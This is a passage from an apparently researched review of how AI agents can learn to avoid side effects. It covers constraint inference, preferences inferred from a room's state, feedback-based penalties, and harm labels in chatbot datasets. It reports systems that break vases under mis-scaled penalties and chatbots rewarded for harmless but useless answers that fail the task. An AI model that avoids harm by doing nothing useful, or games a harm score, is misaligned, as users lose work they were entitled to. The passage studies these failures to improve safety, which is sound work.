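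Another approach does without any reward and allows only what people have already shown to be safe. Kim and colleagues discuss a method by Lindner and colleagues that restricts the agent to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. The method doesn't require guessing what the experts were pursuing, but Kim and colleagues object that the agent can't go beyond those behaviours and may do very badly on a new task. In the office, a robot shown only the walks from A1 to C1 could never visit row 3.

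### Whether ordinary reward learning does as well

If the learner already knows the task reward, it could learn a correction to that reward by standard methods, without treating the result as a constraint. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that this is equivalent to learning a constraint in many cases. A constrained agent typically maximises r − λ · c, where r is the task reward, c is the cost of breaking the constraint, and the algorithm raises λ until the agent obeys. But when the learner also chooses c, λ is redundant. Giving a broken vase a cost of 1 with λ = 5 has the same effect as giving it a cost of 5 with λ = 1. The proof requires that the learner can choose any positive multiple of any cost function available to it.

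Hugessen and colleagues then compared the two approaches on five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most of which had to stay out of part of the space. They measured the reward a robot earned before its first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. Their version of ordinary reward inference, which included several adjustments to stabilise training, earned significantly more reward than a standard constraint method on all four summary statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three.

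It also coped with imperfect demonstrations, which Scobee and Sastry's method can't do because a single violation in the demonstrations rules the constraint out. On one robot, the researchers made 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations unsafe. Both this method and ordinary reward inference kept violations near zero. Ordinary reward inference earned more reward, but the difference was significant only in the 20% case.

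Hugessen and colleagues caution that results varied a lot between runs and that the two approaches used different algorithms to train the robots, and they don't conclude that reward inference is always better. Their result is weak evidence about learning a complete reward function from scratch, because both approaches were given the task reward. It suggests that learning a constraint isn't easier than learning a penalty once the task reward is known. The remaining advantage comes from knowing that reward. The blog post *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* calls this version of the problem only "potentially easier" than inferring a whole reward, and notes that the usual constraint algorithms may be harder to run.

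Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that learning a reward correction takes fewer samples than learning a constraint. But the correction may fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment, and transferring a constraint largely avoids this problem. Suppose a robot loses one point for each second it spends travelling. It watches people make a four-second detour round a vase and infers a penalty of 5 points for breaking it, which explains the detour. In a larger office, where the detour takes 20 seconds, the robot breaks the vase because it loses fewer points that way. A rule that the vase's square is off limits works in both offices.

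Hugessen and colleagues address this by letting a designer use the learned correction as the constraint function in a new problem, where the algorithm finds a new λ large enough for the new office. The 5 points then only have to show which outcomes to avoid, not how bad they are. This works if people would never accept a broken vase. But if they would accept one to save an hour, the designer needs to know how much time they would give up to avoid breaking it, and watching them take a four-second detour doesn't reveal that.

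The same limitation applies to using constraints as a measure of impact. A constraint only separates what is forbidden from what isn't, but d is supposed to rank a scratched floor below a broken vase and a broken vase below a fire. A constraint on states also has no baseline. If a colleague has already knocked the vase over, a robot that has learned to avoid broken vases may stay out of the room, even though it didn't cause the damage. Demonstrations could in principle teach a graded measure, because people take longer detours to protect things that matter more, but the demonstrations would need to include detours of many different lengths.

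The data may never single out one constraint, so Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the set of all constraints that are feasible given the expert's behaviour. They give two exploration strategies that reduce the error in the estimated costs, and they bound the number of samples needed. These samples come from the agent's exploration instead of from people, so the strategies reduce human effort only indirectly. A cautious designer could forbid whatever any constraint in the set forbids, but after the walk from A1 to C1 that would again mean forbidding most of the office.

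### What an unbroken vase reveals

Krakovna suggested that an AI could infer what matters to people from how they have arranged a room, so it may not need to watch anyone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), makes this idea precise. When a robot is switched on, people have usually been acting in its surroundings for some time. Vases break easily and don't repair themselves, so an intact vase in a busy room suggests that somebody has been taking care not to break it.

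The method treats the room as the last frame of a film and considers every way in which the film could have gone. Let s₀ be the state the robot sees, θ the unknown weights in the person's reward function, and T the number of steps for which the person has been acting. Then

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(s₋T) · Π π(a | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over all histories of T steps that end in s₀, and the product runs over the steps of each history. P(s₋T) is the probability of the starting state, π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person with reward weights θ takes action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to the next state, s′. The algorithm searches for the θ that makes the observed state most probable.

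Suppose the robot knows that one person has crossed the office once, by either the fast or the slow route. If the person doesn't care about the vase, it survives only if they happened to take the slow route, which has a probability of 1.8%. If the person values the vase at 10 points, the fast route scores −20 and the vase survives with a probability of 99.8%. Finding the vase intact is therefore about 55 times as likely if the person cares. This is nearly as much evidence as the robot would get from watching the person take the detour, and it requires no demonstrations or labels.

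Shah and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated person in small grids. The robot had its own task, saw only the current state, and added the inferred reward to its task reward. In a room with a vase on the shortest path, it went round the vase. It also learned that breaking a toy train that moved by itself was bad, without concluding that the train should stay in any particular place. A simple penalty on departures from the initial state also penalises the train's normal movement.

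In both of these rooms, the inferred reward acts like an impact penalty, but it can also favour change. In another grid, the simulated person had been picking apples and putting them in a basket. The robot had no task of its own, but it inferred that people wanted apples in the basket and went on picking them, whereas an impact penalty would have kept it idle. Another grid had a toy train that ran on a limited supply of batteries. Using up a battery is irreversible, so a penalty on lost options, such as relative reachability, penalises this. The person had already been using batteries to keep the train running, so the inferred reward allowed the robot to do the same.

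Inferring preferences has an advantage over measuring impact alone, because people welcome many changes. If staff have replaced the flowers in an office every Monday, a robot that infers their preferences can throw out the wilted ones, while a penalty relative to inaction would discourage it from doing so. But the robot loses some of the protection that Naiff and Goel want from low impact. If the apples were in the basket because a shop had delivered them, a robot that wrongly inferred a wish for more could pick every apple on the tree, whereas a robot with a mistaken impact measure and no task would have done nothing.

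Shah and colleagues also included a room in which the method fails. The vase is on the robot's path but far from the person's. The person would have left it intact whether or not they cared about it, so the robot learns nothing from its condition and breaks it. Simple impact penalties protect this vase. The walk from A1 to C1 has the same problem, because a person avoiding the vase looks the same as a person with no use for its square. A robot that is stronger than people, or has different tasks, will meet many objects that people have left alone only because they had no reason to touch them.

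### From small grids to learned models

The original algorithm considers all possible histories, using a known model of the environment and a hand-written list of features, including one for broken vases. A robot with a camera in a real office would have neither the model nor the list. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces both with neural networks. One network learns useful features for describing states, and others learn to predict which action and which earlier state probably led to the current one. The method simulates backwards from the observed state to produce plausible pasts, then adjusts the reward so that an agent acting on it would behave much as in those pasts.

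They tested it on simulated robots with many joints, and showed that it could reproduce some skills from a single state sampled while another agent was performing them, which is impressively little data. For example, the posture of a robot balancing on one leg shows a lot about what it is trying to do. But these experiments were about imitating skills, and a posture depends on what the robot has just been doing. The condition of a vase may depend on months of behaviour by several people, and the learned models would have to simulate backwards for that long without producing pasts that never happened.

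The inference also depends on what the robot believes about the past. Suppose a careless person would knock over a vase on a shelf on 1% of crossings, and a careful person never would. The table shows how the evidence changes with the number of crossings.

| Crossings since the vase arrived | Chance that it is intact if nobody takes care | How strongly an intact vase favours care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 to 1 |
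| 10 | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 152 to 1 |

If the robot overestimates how often people have crossed the room, say 500 times instead of 10, it will infer with near certainty from very weak evidence that they care about the vase. If it underestimates the number, it will overlook strong evidence that they care. Misjudging how easily the vase breaks causes similar errors. The robot will be needlessly careful if it mistakes a plastic vase for glass. If it mistakes glass for plastic, it will infer that the vase survived without anyone taking care, and will have no reason to go round it.

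Visible damage can also mislead the robot. If an office has had a broken lock for months, the robot can infer that the staff don't mind broken locks, although they may have been too busy to call a locksmith or unable to pay for one. To avoid this mistake, the robot's model of people would have to include their time, money and knowledge. An impact measure that compares outcomes with those of inaction can discourage the robot from breaking another lock without an explanation of why the first one is still broken.

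## Learning side-effect penalties from direct feedback

A robot that can't tell whether the staff mind a broken lock could ask them. Several researchers have built agents that receive the task reward from the designer and use people's answers to learn a separate penalty for side effects. This approach is close to what Naiff and Goel propose.

The learned penalty differs from d in what people judge. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) defines negative side effects as immediate, undesired effects that the agent's model leaves out. A person labeling an action therefore judges whether its immediate result is bad, which is a narrower question than how far the result departs from a baseline. Mending a vase gets no penalty because the result isn't bad, and opening the front door may get none if the wind doesn't break the vase until later.

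### The task comes first

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, rank the two objectives instead of adding them up. Let V(π) be the expected task reward of a policy π, V* the highest task reward any policy can achieve, and N(π) the expected total penalty for side effects. The agent then has to

minimise N(π), subject to V* − V(π) ≤ δ

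where δ, the slack, is the amount of task reward the agent may give up. In the office, the slow route takes four seconds longer. The robot goes round the vase if δ is at least 4 and drives through it if δ is smaller, however large the penalty.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) uses a test domain in which a robot pushes a box across a simulated room of 15 by 15 squares. Each move takes one unit of time, and pushing the box over a rug or knocking over a vase incurs a penalty of 5. Suppose the robot has three routes and incurs the penalty for every square of rug it crosses.

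| Route | Moves | Squares of rug | Penalty | Smallest slack that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 20 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Over one corner of the rug | 22 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Round the rug | 24 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The designer can state the slack in moves or seconds and doesn't have to choose β. Multiplying every penalty by ten doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so the designer no longer needs the penalty's overall scale, which similarity judgements can't supply. The ratios between penalties still matter, because the agent adds them up and may have to compare three scratches with one broken vase.

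But the ranking also reverses the priority that Naiff and Goel want, which is to limit impact even if the task suffers. With a slack, an overestimated penalty can reduce task reward by at most δ, but nothing limits the harm when every safe route would lose more than that. In their overview of the field, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) accept that this makes the approach unsuitable for safety-critical side effects. They also note that choosing the slack requires user feedback, because it depends on what users will tolerate.

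With several robots, a side effect can depend on what two of them do together. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to such cases. In two test domains, robots that coordinated did better than those that didn't.

### Feedback on the box-pushing robot

To collect feedback, the box-pushing robot follows its quickest route, and a simulated person approves or rejects each action. The robot then plans again without the rejected actions. With a feedback budget of 500, this worked no better than no feedback. If the person rejects pushing the box over one part of the rug, the robot may push it over another part that the person hasn't judged. A second version, which trained a classifier on the person's answers to predict which other actions they would reject, caused fewer side effects.

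The test was hard for both versions because Saisubramanian and Zilberstein set the slack to zero, and the robot ignored feedback whenever following it would have exceeded the slack. In the example in the table above, the robot would have gone straight across the rug whatever feedback the person gave.

They were mainly interested in having the person change the room instead of the robot. After seeing at most five sample routes, a simulated designer could choose a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route, such as putting a protective sheet over the rug. This takes very little human effort if the robot repeats the same task for months. But the simulated designer already knew the penalty for every side effect, and covering one rug doesn't teach the robot anything about other rugs.

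### What each form of feedback reveals

Anand and Saisubramanian compare several ways of giving feedback. Each action gets a penalty of 0 if it is harmless, 5 if it does mild damage and 10 if it does severe damage. If the feedback shows only that an action is unacceptable, the robot assumes the damage is severe.

The table applies the researchers' labelling rules to a robot that is about to move right and break a vase on a carpet. Breaking the vase counts as mild damage, and the robot's other three moves are harmless.

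| Form of feedback | What the person does | Penalty for moving right (truth: 5) | Penalty for the harmless moves (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Rejects right and approves the rest | 10 | 0 |
| Annotated approval | Also says that the damage is mild | 5 | 0 |
| Correction | Stops the robot and sends it up | 10 | 0 for up, 10 for down and left |
| Ranking | Picks up over right, then has to pick between down and left | 10 | 0 for up, 0 for one of the others and 10 for the last |
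| Demonstration | Moves up | 10 | No new labels |

Approval leads the robot to overstate mild damage, and correction leads it to penalise harmless alternatives as well as harmful ones. If every move does some damage, the person corrects the robot with the least harmful move, which the robot then records as harmless. Ranking has the same fault when both options are harmful, because the person must still rank one above the other. With a demonstration, the robot penalises its own choice whenever the person's differs. If the robot had been going left, which is harmless, and the person had gone up, left would have received a penalty of 10.

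The robot can also track where a person looks and treat actions as acceptable when their outcomes match the direction of the person's gaze. This takes little effort from the person, but looking doesn't always signal approval, since people also look at things they don't want to happen, such as a vase about to fall.

In the simulations, corrections alone needed the fewest answers to reduce side effects. This may be because one correction labels every move in a square, and a robot that needs only one good move per square loses little if it wrongly avoids two others. If so, it supports Naiff and Goel's claim that overestimates mostly reduce performance. However, corrections require somebody to watch the robot all the time. Approval took more answers to reach the same result. Ranking was less effective alone but helped when combined with corrections.

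The best order for combining two forms of feedback varied between domains. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot was pushing a box, but after them when it was avoiding vases.

### Choosing where and how to ask

Since nobody can know the best order in advance, Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose it. Their method groups similar states into clusters, such as squares without a vase, squares with a vase on carpet and squares with a vase on a hard floor. The robot asks about a few states from each cluster, compares the answers with its predictions, and in the next round asks more about the clusters where its predictions were worse. With 20 questions, and prediction errors divided 10%, 30% and 60% between the clusters, it would ask 2, 6 and 12 about them, respectively.

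The method chooses a form of feedback by scoring each one on how informative it has been so far, how likely the person is to answer in that form, and how much time or thought an answer takes. Forms it has rarely tried get a bonus. A classifier then extends the labels to states that nobody has judged.

The researchers compared the adaptive method with a robot that ignores side effects, one that knows the true penalties, and four other ways of choosing questions. These four were picking the form of feedback with the lowest cost, picking the form the person is most likely to answer, choosing states at random, and using an existing method called reward inference, which chooses forms by estimating how reliably people answer in each. Across four domains, the adaptive method's average penalty was similar to or lower than that of the other ways of choosing. The next table gives the average cost of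 completing the task, where lower is better.

| Domain | Side effect | Ignores side effects | Knows the true penalties | Reward inference | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | Damaging grass, worse if there are puddles | 36.1 | 51.4 | 40.1 | 49.2 |
| Vases | Breaking a vase, worse on a hard floor | 36.0 | 54.5 | 37.4 | 63.0 |
| Box pushing | Pushing an unwrapped box through a hazard zone | 39.8 | 44.6 | 42.2 | 46.2 |
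| Atari Freeway | Being hit by a car | 61,661 | 3,760 | 71,717 | 1,727 |

Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that the method reduces side effects without substantially affecting the task. That is fair for box pushing, where the task cost rose by 16%, but less so for the vases, where it rose by 75%. The cost with the vases was also 16% higher than for the robot that knew the true penalties, so the learned penalty was probably too high in some situations. The Freeway figures are hard to interpret because the robot that knew the true penalties did much worse than the one that learned them.

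In these experiments, the robot minimises the task cost plus the penalty with equal weights (the usual formula with β = 1) and no slack, so errors in the size of the penalty directly change its behaviour. Each step costs 1, so a robot with the true penalties will walk up to five extra steps to save a vase on carpet and up to ten to save one on a hard floor. A robot trained only on approvals will walk up to ten for either, and if it has to break one of the two, it has no reason to choose to break the one on carpet.

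The learning problem was also very small. In the vase domain, the classifier's only inputs were whether a square had a vase and whether the floor was carpeted, with three possible combinations. The robot didn't have to learn from camera images that vases mattered. Its simulated judges answered immediately and accurately, and it was told in advance how much effort each form of feedback would take them. Only the Freeway domain used recordings of real people.

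### Asking only about what could change the plan

A robot can ask its user fewer questions by skipping anything it would never have reason to change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a room into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission.

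In their example, a robot has to cross an office and turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet. Three other plans require opening a door, and two of those also require moving a box. The office has a third box and another closed door, but the best plan never disturbs them, whatever the user permits. The robot therefore needs to ask about at most four things: the carpet, the door and the first two boxes.

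To find these relevant features, the robot first works out its best plan with no restrictions and notes what that plan changes. It then forbids those changes, plans again and notes any new changes. It repeats this until it has considered every combination of the features it has found. Four features have 16 combinations, but a shortcut lets the robot skip 11 of them.

The robot can often stop before the fourth question. If the user doesn't mind a dirty carpet, it can use its best plan after one question. If the user forbids both dirtying the carpet and opening the door, none of the four plans is allowed, so the robot stops after two. If the user forbids dirtying the carpet but allows opening the door, the robot asks about the first box, and asks about the second only if it may not move the first. The robot asks 1.9 questions on average if each answer is equally likely to be yes or no.

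Zhang and colleagues mainly study a robot that may interrupt the user only once, with a question about k features. They choose the features by minimax regret, which minimizes the worst-case loss relative to the best plan the user would have permitted. Suppose the robot can ask about one feature, and its safe plan takes 30 seconds, crossing the carpet takes 10, and going through the door takes 14. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids the carpet but would have permitted the door, which wastes 16 seconds. If it asks about the door, the worst case is the reverse, which wastes 20, so it asks about the carpet.

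In 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, the algorithm always found the question with the lowest possible regret. Its advantage over a simpler, greedy method was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four of them. When few carpets were relevant, it made little difference how the robot chose which ones to ask about.

The trials measured regret and did not measure how many questions the method saved. But the number of questions it needs depends on how many features the robot would have reason to change, which can be far smaller than the number of features in the room. In exchange, the robot has to do more computation. In the worst case it has to plan once for every combination of those features, which is about a million times for 20 features.

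The method also assumes that each answer is independent of the others, so the robot learns nothing about one carpet from permission to dirty another. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that are known to share an answer, such as boxes that are either all movable or all off limits. Anand and Saisubramanian's classifier generalises between features by itself, but it can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' robot never changes a listed feature without permission, provided its model of the room is correct, but it can't ask about a feature that the list leaves out, such as the vase.

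Sometimes the robot starts without a plan it knows is safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the robot ask questions until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. They order the questions to keep the expected number low.

### How much people will put up with

Both the slack and the penalties are supposed to reflect what users will tolerate, so Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They first recruited 500 people for a questionnaire about their English and their familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 of them to the main surveys, choosing only people over 30 because earlier research had found older participants less likely to game the system. After discarding responses that were incomplete or took less than a minute, they had 180 valid responses for each of two domains.

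One survey was about a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The other was about a self-driving car that goes fast over potholes, giving its passengers a bumpy ride, and brakes hard at stop signs.

| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.7% | 87.8% for bumps, 57.2% for hard braking |
| Mean tolerance score, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 (± 0.20) | 3.17 (± 0.17) |
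| Gave a score of 3 or more | 66.1% | 75% |
| Trust unaffected | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Trust may fall if the problem continues | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Would help by changing the surroundings | 74.5% | 92.5% |

Respondents disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The margins in the second row are 95% confidence intervals, which imply standard deviations of about 1.35 for the household robot and 1.14 for the car. Tolerance for a wet wall therefore varied almost as much as if people had spread their answers evenly over the five scores, which would give a standard deviation of 1.41. Two respondents picked at random would agree only 51% of the time on whether hard braking is tolerable. A single slack would therefore suit many people badly, which raises the problem of how to combine different tolerances.

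This is consistent with Naiff and Goel's expectation that people agree about impact, since the survey measured which effects people would accept, not how large they thought the effects were. Two people can agree that the wall is soaked and disagree about whether it matters. The survey also didn't measure how much extra cleaning time people would accept to keep the wall dry, which a designer needs to know to set δ. And the participants were imagining machines they didn't own. Of those willing to protect the wall with a sheet, 64% said they would pay $10 for it, but the payment was hypothetical.

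### Preferences with reasons

The work described so far gives the robot its task reward. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) instead learn the task and the safety requirements together from people's preferences, and ask people to give a reason when safety decides their choice. Their agent drives a simulated racing car and should cover as much of the track as possible without touching the grass.

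They first trained a world model on 600 recorded drives. A person then drove inside this learned simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, leaving the road on purpose in some of them. Using the simulator meant that no real car had to crash. An older method generates clips by searching for informative ones, which took over three minutes per clip on their computer, or about four hours for 75 clips.

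A person then compared clips in pairs, saying whether each was safe and choosing the better one only if both were. The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the probability it is trained to predict depends on why one clip was preferred. The target is 100% for the safe clip if the other is unsafe, and 75% for the preferred clip if both are safe.

Under the formula, a 75% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite gap gives exactly 100%, so training keeps widening the reward gap between safe and unsafe clips. Ordinary preference learning uses 100% for every clear choice, so the reasons work by reducing the weight of choices unrelated to safety. They also give a hint about the size of the gap, which choices alone don't, although the researchers picked the 75% themselves.

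After 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without reasons (p = .0036, or .0215 if people could also call two clips equal). It slowed down on bends and covered less track, significantly less than the version that allowed ties (p = .0058). Giving reasons took people little time, as the table shows.

| Feedback | Time per comparison | Total for 500 |
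|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 7.1 seconds | 59 minutes |
| Preferences, with ties allowed | 7.4 seconds | 62 minutes |
| Preferences with reasons | 7.9 seconds | 66 minutes |

In a harder version with potholes and other cars, people named the most serious problem in the clips, and the researchers gave each problem its own weight. Reducing the weight for hitting cars from 1 to 0.98 led to more collisions and also to slightly more contact with potholes, because collisions pushed the car into them. So changing the weight for one problem can affect how often another occurs, even when the weights look independent.

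A second person labelled the same 600 pairs, which allows a rare comparison between agreement about harm and agreement about quality. Both people skipped 172 pairs, partly because the world model had produced garbled images. When both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs in which at least one clip was unsafe, and on 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe. Counting pairs that only one person skipped as disagreements raises these figures to 12% and 27%.

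This fits the idea that people agree more about harm than about what is better, but the comparison involves only two people, and neither agreement figure is corrected for chance. Both people also knew the rule that grass was unsafe, so they mostly had to agree on where the car was, which is easier than agreeing on what counts as harm.

Mistakes about safety did far more damage than mistakes about quality. When the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car trained with reasons drove only somewhat worse and still kept off the grass. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips instead, it tolerated errors in up to 10% of them but failed above 15%.

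None of these studies compares the human time needed to learn a penalty with the time needed to learn the full reward on the same task. Anand and Saisubramanian always supply the task reward, as do Zhang and colleagues, while Kazantzidis and colleagues always learn it. The racing track would suit a direct comparison because it already has a scoring rule that gives 10 points for each new piece of road. One car could receive that rule and learn from people only which clips are unsafe, while the other learned everything from comparisons. The experiment would measure how many minutes of human time each car needs to cover the same distance with the same time on the grass.

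## Separate human labels for harm and usefulness in language models

The agreement figures from the racing track came from only two people. Researchers who train chatbots have collected far larger sets of judgements, in which people judge the same answers separately for harm and usefulness. These sets show which question people agree on more, but not how many minutes of human time a learner needs for each.

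Harm and impact are different. An office assistant program that moves ten years of files to a new system at the staff's request makes a large change without harming anyone. If a chatbot insults one person, the harm is real but almost nothing else in the world changes. Harm labels, like the box-pushing robot's penalties, therefore test Naiff and Goel's claim only indirectly.

### Two judgements of every answer

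Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, started with questions that people had written to get harmful answers from a chatbot. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, generated several answers to each question, and more than 70 crowdworkers judged them.

The crowdworkers first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and animal abuse. They labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. The same answer can rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness, such as a detailed recipe given to someone who asks how to make methamphetamine.

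The larger version of the data has about 334,000 safety labels, roughly three for each distinct answer, and about 362,000 comparisons of each kind. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) followed the same procedure to train a series of chatbots. They also had people judge the first round of answers in the conventional way, with one overall preference covering both harm and helpfulness.

### How often people agreed

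The table gives the agreement rates from both studies. The last column corrects for chance. It is the amount by which agreement exceeded chance, divided by the largest possible excess, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Study | Question | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Is this answer safe? | 81.68% | 50.6% | 0.63 |
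| Ji and colleagues | Which answer is more helpful? | 62.39% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ji and colleagues | Which answer is less harmful? | 60.91% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Dai and colleagues | Helpfulness | 69.00% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Dai and colleagues | Safety | 66.53% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Dai and colleagues | Overall preference | 61.65% | 50% | 0.23 |

The chance rate in the first row is calculated from the share of safe labels, 44.64%. The other chance rates are based on the assumption that raters had to pick one of two answers. The safety figure from Dai and colleagues could refer to the yes-or-no label or to the ranking. This hardly affects the correction, because their starting model gave harmful answers about half the time, so chance agreement is near 50% either way.

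The first row compares a yes-or-no question about harm with a ranking question about helpfulness, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that people agree more about harm than about value. When people ranked answers on both, they agreed slightly less about harm than about helpfulness, and the other study's safety figure is also lower than its helpfulness figure. Neither study reports agreement on a yes-or-no question about helpfulness, such as whether an answer does what the user asked. People might agree on that as often as they agree on safety.

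The format could explain the whole gap between the first row and the third. Suppose every answer has a true level of harm, raters perceive it with some random error, and both follow bell curves. Raters who agree on 82% of yes-or-no labels would then also agree on about 82% of comparisons between answers drawn at random from the whole collection. But the crowdworkers compared answers to the same question, which are often about equally harmful. If only a tenth of the variation in harm comes from differences between answers to the same question, the same raters with the same errors would agree on about 61% of comparisons, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

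Crowdworkers also had guidance for the harm rankings that they lacked for the helpfulness rankings. They saw the safety labels before they ranked the answers, and they had to put every safe answer above every unsafe one. If one pair in ten contained a safe answer and an unsafe one, and everyone agreed on those pairs, agreement on the remaining pairs would be only about 57%. So people seem to agree fairly well on whether an answer is safe, but hardly at all on how to rank two safe answers or two unsafe ones.

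This is more encouraging for an impact limit, which needs only the line, than for a weighted penalty. Asking about harm and helpfulness separately is also worthwhile, because each question produced more agreement than asking for one overall preference. When researchers checked a tenth of the crowdworkers' judgements, they approved at least 90% of those on harm and helpfulness separately, but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences. Naiff and Goel want to measure impact apart from utility, and these results suggest that raters would find the separate questions easier.

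All these raters worked for the same project, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of views.

### The less harmful of two bad answers

Ranking two answers by harm doesn't show whether the less harmful one is acceptable. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Helpful and Harmless, an older, widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot, then picked the more harmful of its two answers without a definition of harm to work from.

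The auditors hand-labelled a random tenth of the answers that had won these comparisons, about 4,200. Only 11.8% were the kind of answer the dataset was meant to teach, such as a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 43.7% were harmful and had won because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot had failed to do anything useful, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of punctuation.

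That last group resembles a robot that stays in its dock. Doing nothing is an easy way to score well on harm, so a system trained on these comparisons may learn to fail at its task. The harmful group again shows the effect of the free constant. If people compare two answers that both explain how to steal a car, the preferred answer's score goes up, but the comparison doesn't show whether either answer crosses a limit.

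The dataset also has no labels for severity. Some crowdworkers tried to get the chatbot to talk about farts, and others asked about violent crimes. Chehbouni and colleagues object that every example carries equal weight. Training an impact measure this way would do little to make it place a fire further from the baseline than a scratched floor.

### A cost with a fixed zero

Dai and colleagues solve the problem of the missing limit by combining both kinds of label. They train a reward model R on the helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and a separate cost model C on the harm labels. Say A is the answer that a person called more harmful and B is the other one. Let s be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The loss for the cost model is

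−ln σ(C(A) − C(B)) − ln σ(s_A · C(A)) − ln σ(s_B · C(B))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The first term is the ordinary comparison loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

Suppose both answers are unsafe, and the model gives them costs of 1.5 and 0.5. The comparison term is 0.31 and the total loss is 0.99. If the model subtracts 2 from both costs, the comparison term stays at 0.31, but both answers now count as safe and the total loss rises to 2.99. The yes-or-no labels therefore fix the constant that comparisons alone leave undetermined. The same method should work for impact if raters say which history departs further from the baseline and whether each departure is acceptable. The acceptability label is still a judgement of value, like the ten questions that located a boundary for SIRL's distances.

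The chatbot then learns to maximise average reward while keeping average cost within a limit. This is a weaker constraint than limiting the cost of every answer. If unsafe answers cost 4, safe ones cost −1 and the limit is zero, the chatbot can give one unsafe answer in five and still stay within the limit. Dai and colleagues add a margin that the designer can raise to make unsafe answers rarer.

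They also avoid choosing β by hand. Training raises the weight on cost while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it once the average is within the limit. For comparison, they tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high ones improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones gave worse results than the changing weight. This matters for Naiff and Goel's plan to tune β, because no single value gave the best results here. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the answers to the test questions harmful, down from 53.08% before.

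The harm rankings were useful despite their noise. Ji and colleagues trained several versions of the chatbot and had GPT-4, a larger language model, compare each version's answers with those of the original Alpaca-7B.

| What the training used | Preferred for helpfulness | Preferred for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rankings, plus harm rankings and safety labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| A harm score from 14 yes-or-no classifiers, taking the highest | 74.00% | 64.50% |
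| The same classifiers, taking the average | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One combined preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Two people may barely agree on which of two answers is worse, but a model trained on about 30,000 comparisons can average out much of the noise. Labels with low agreement therefore still have value, though the model needs more of them.

The cost model matched the human safety labels in 95.62% of test cases and the harm rankings in 74.37%, while the reward model matched 78.13% of the helpfulness rankings. These figures come from an earlier, smaller dataset. If two raters agree on 81.68% of labels, no model can match a randomly chosen rater more than about 90% of the time, so the labels in the smaller dataset were probably more consistent. Accuracy on the safety labels dropped to about 85% in Dai and colleagues' later rounds, which included questions from researchers attacking the chatbot.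 Accuracy on easy cases is therefore a poor guide to how a harm or impact measure will perform against a system that looks for its mistakes.

### Records of what an agent did

A chatbot's answer has no obvious baseline, and any effect on the world depends on what the reader does next. Agents that use tools are closer to Naiff and Goel's setting because they send emails, delete files and move money themselves. Their logs are also close to observation histories. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, write such a log as

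τ = (a₁, ω₁, …, a_N, ω_N)

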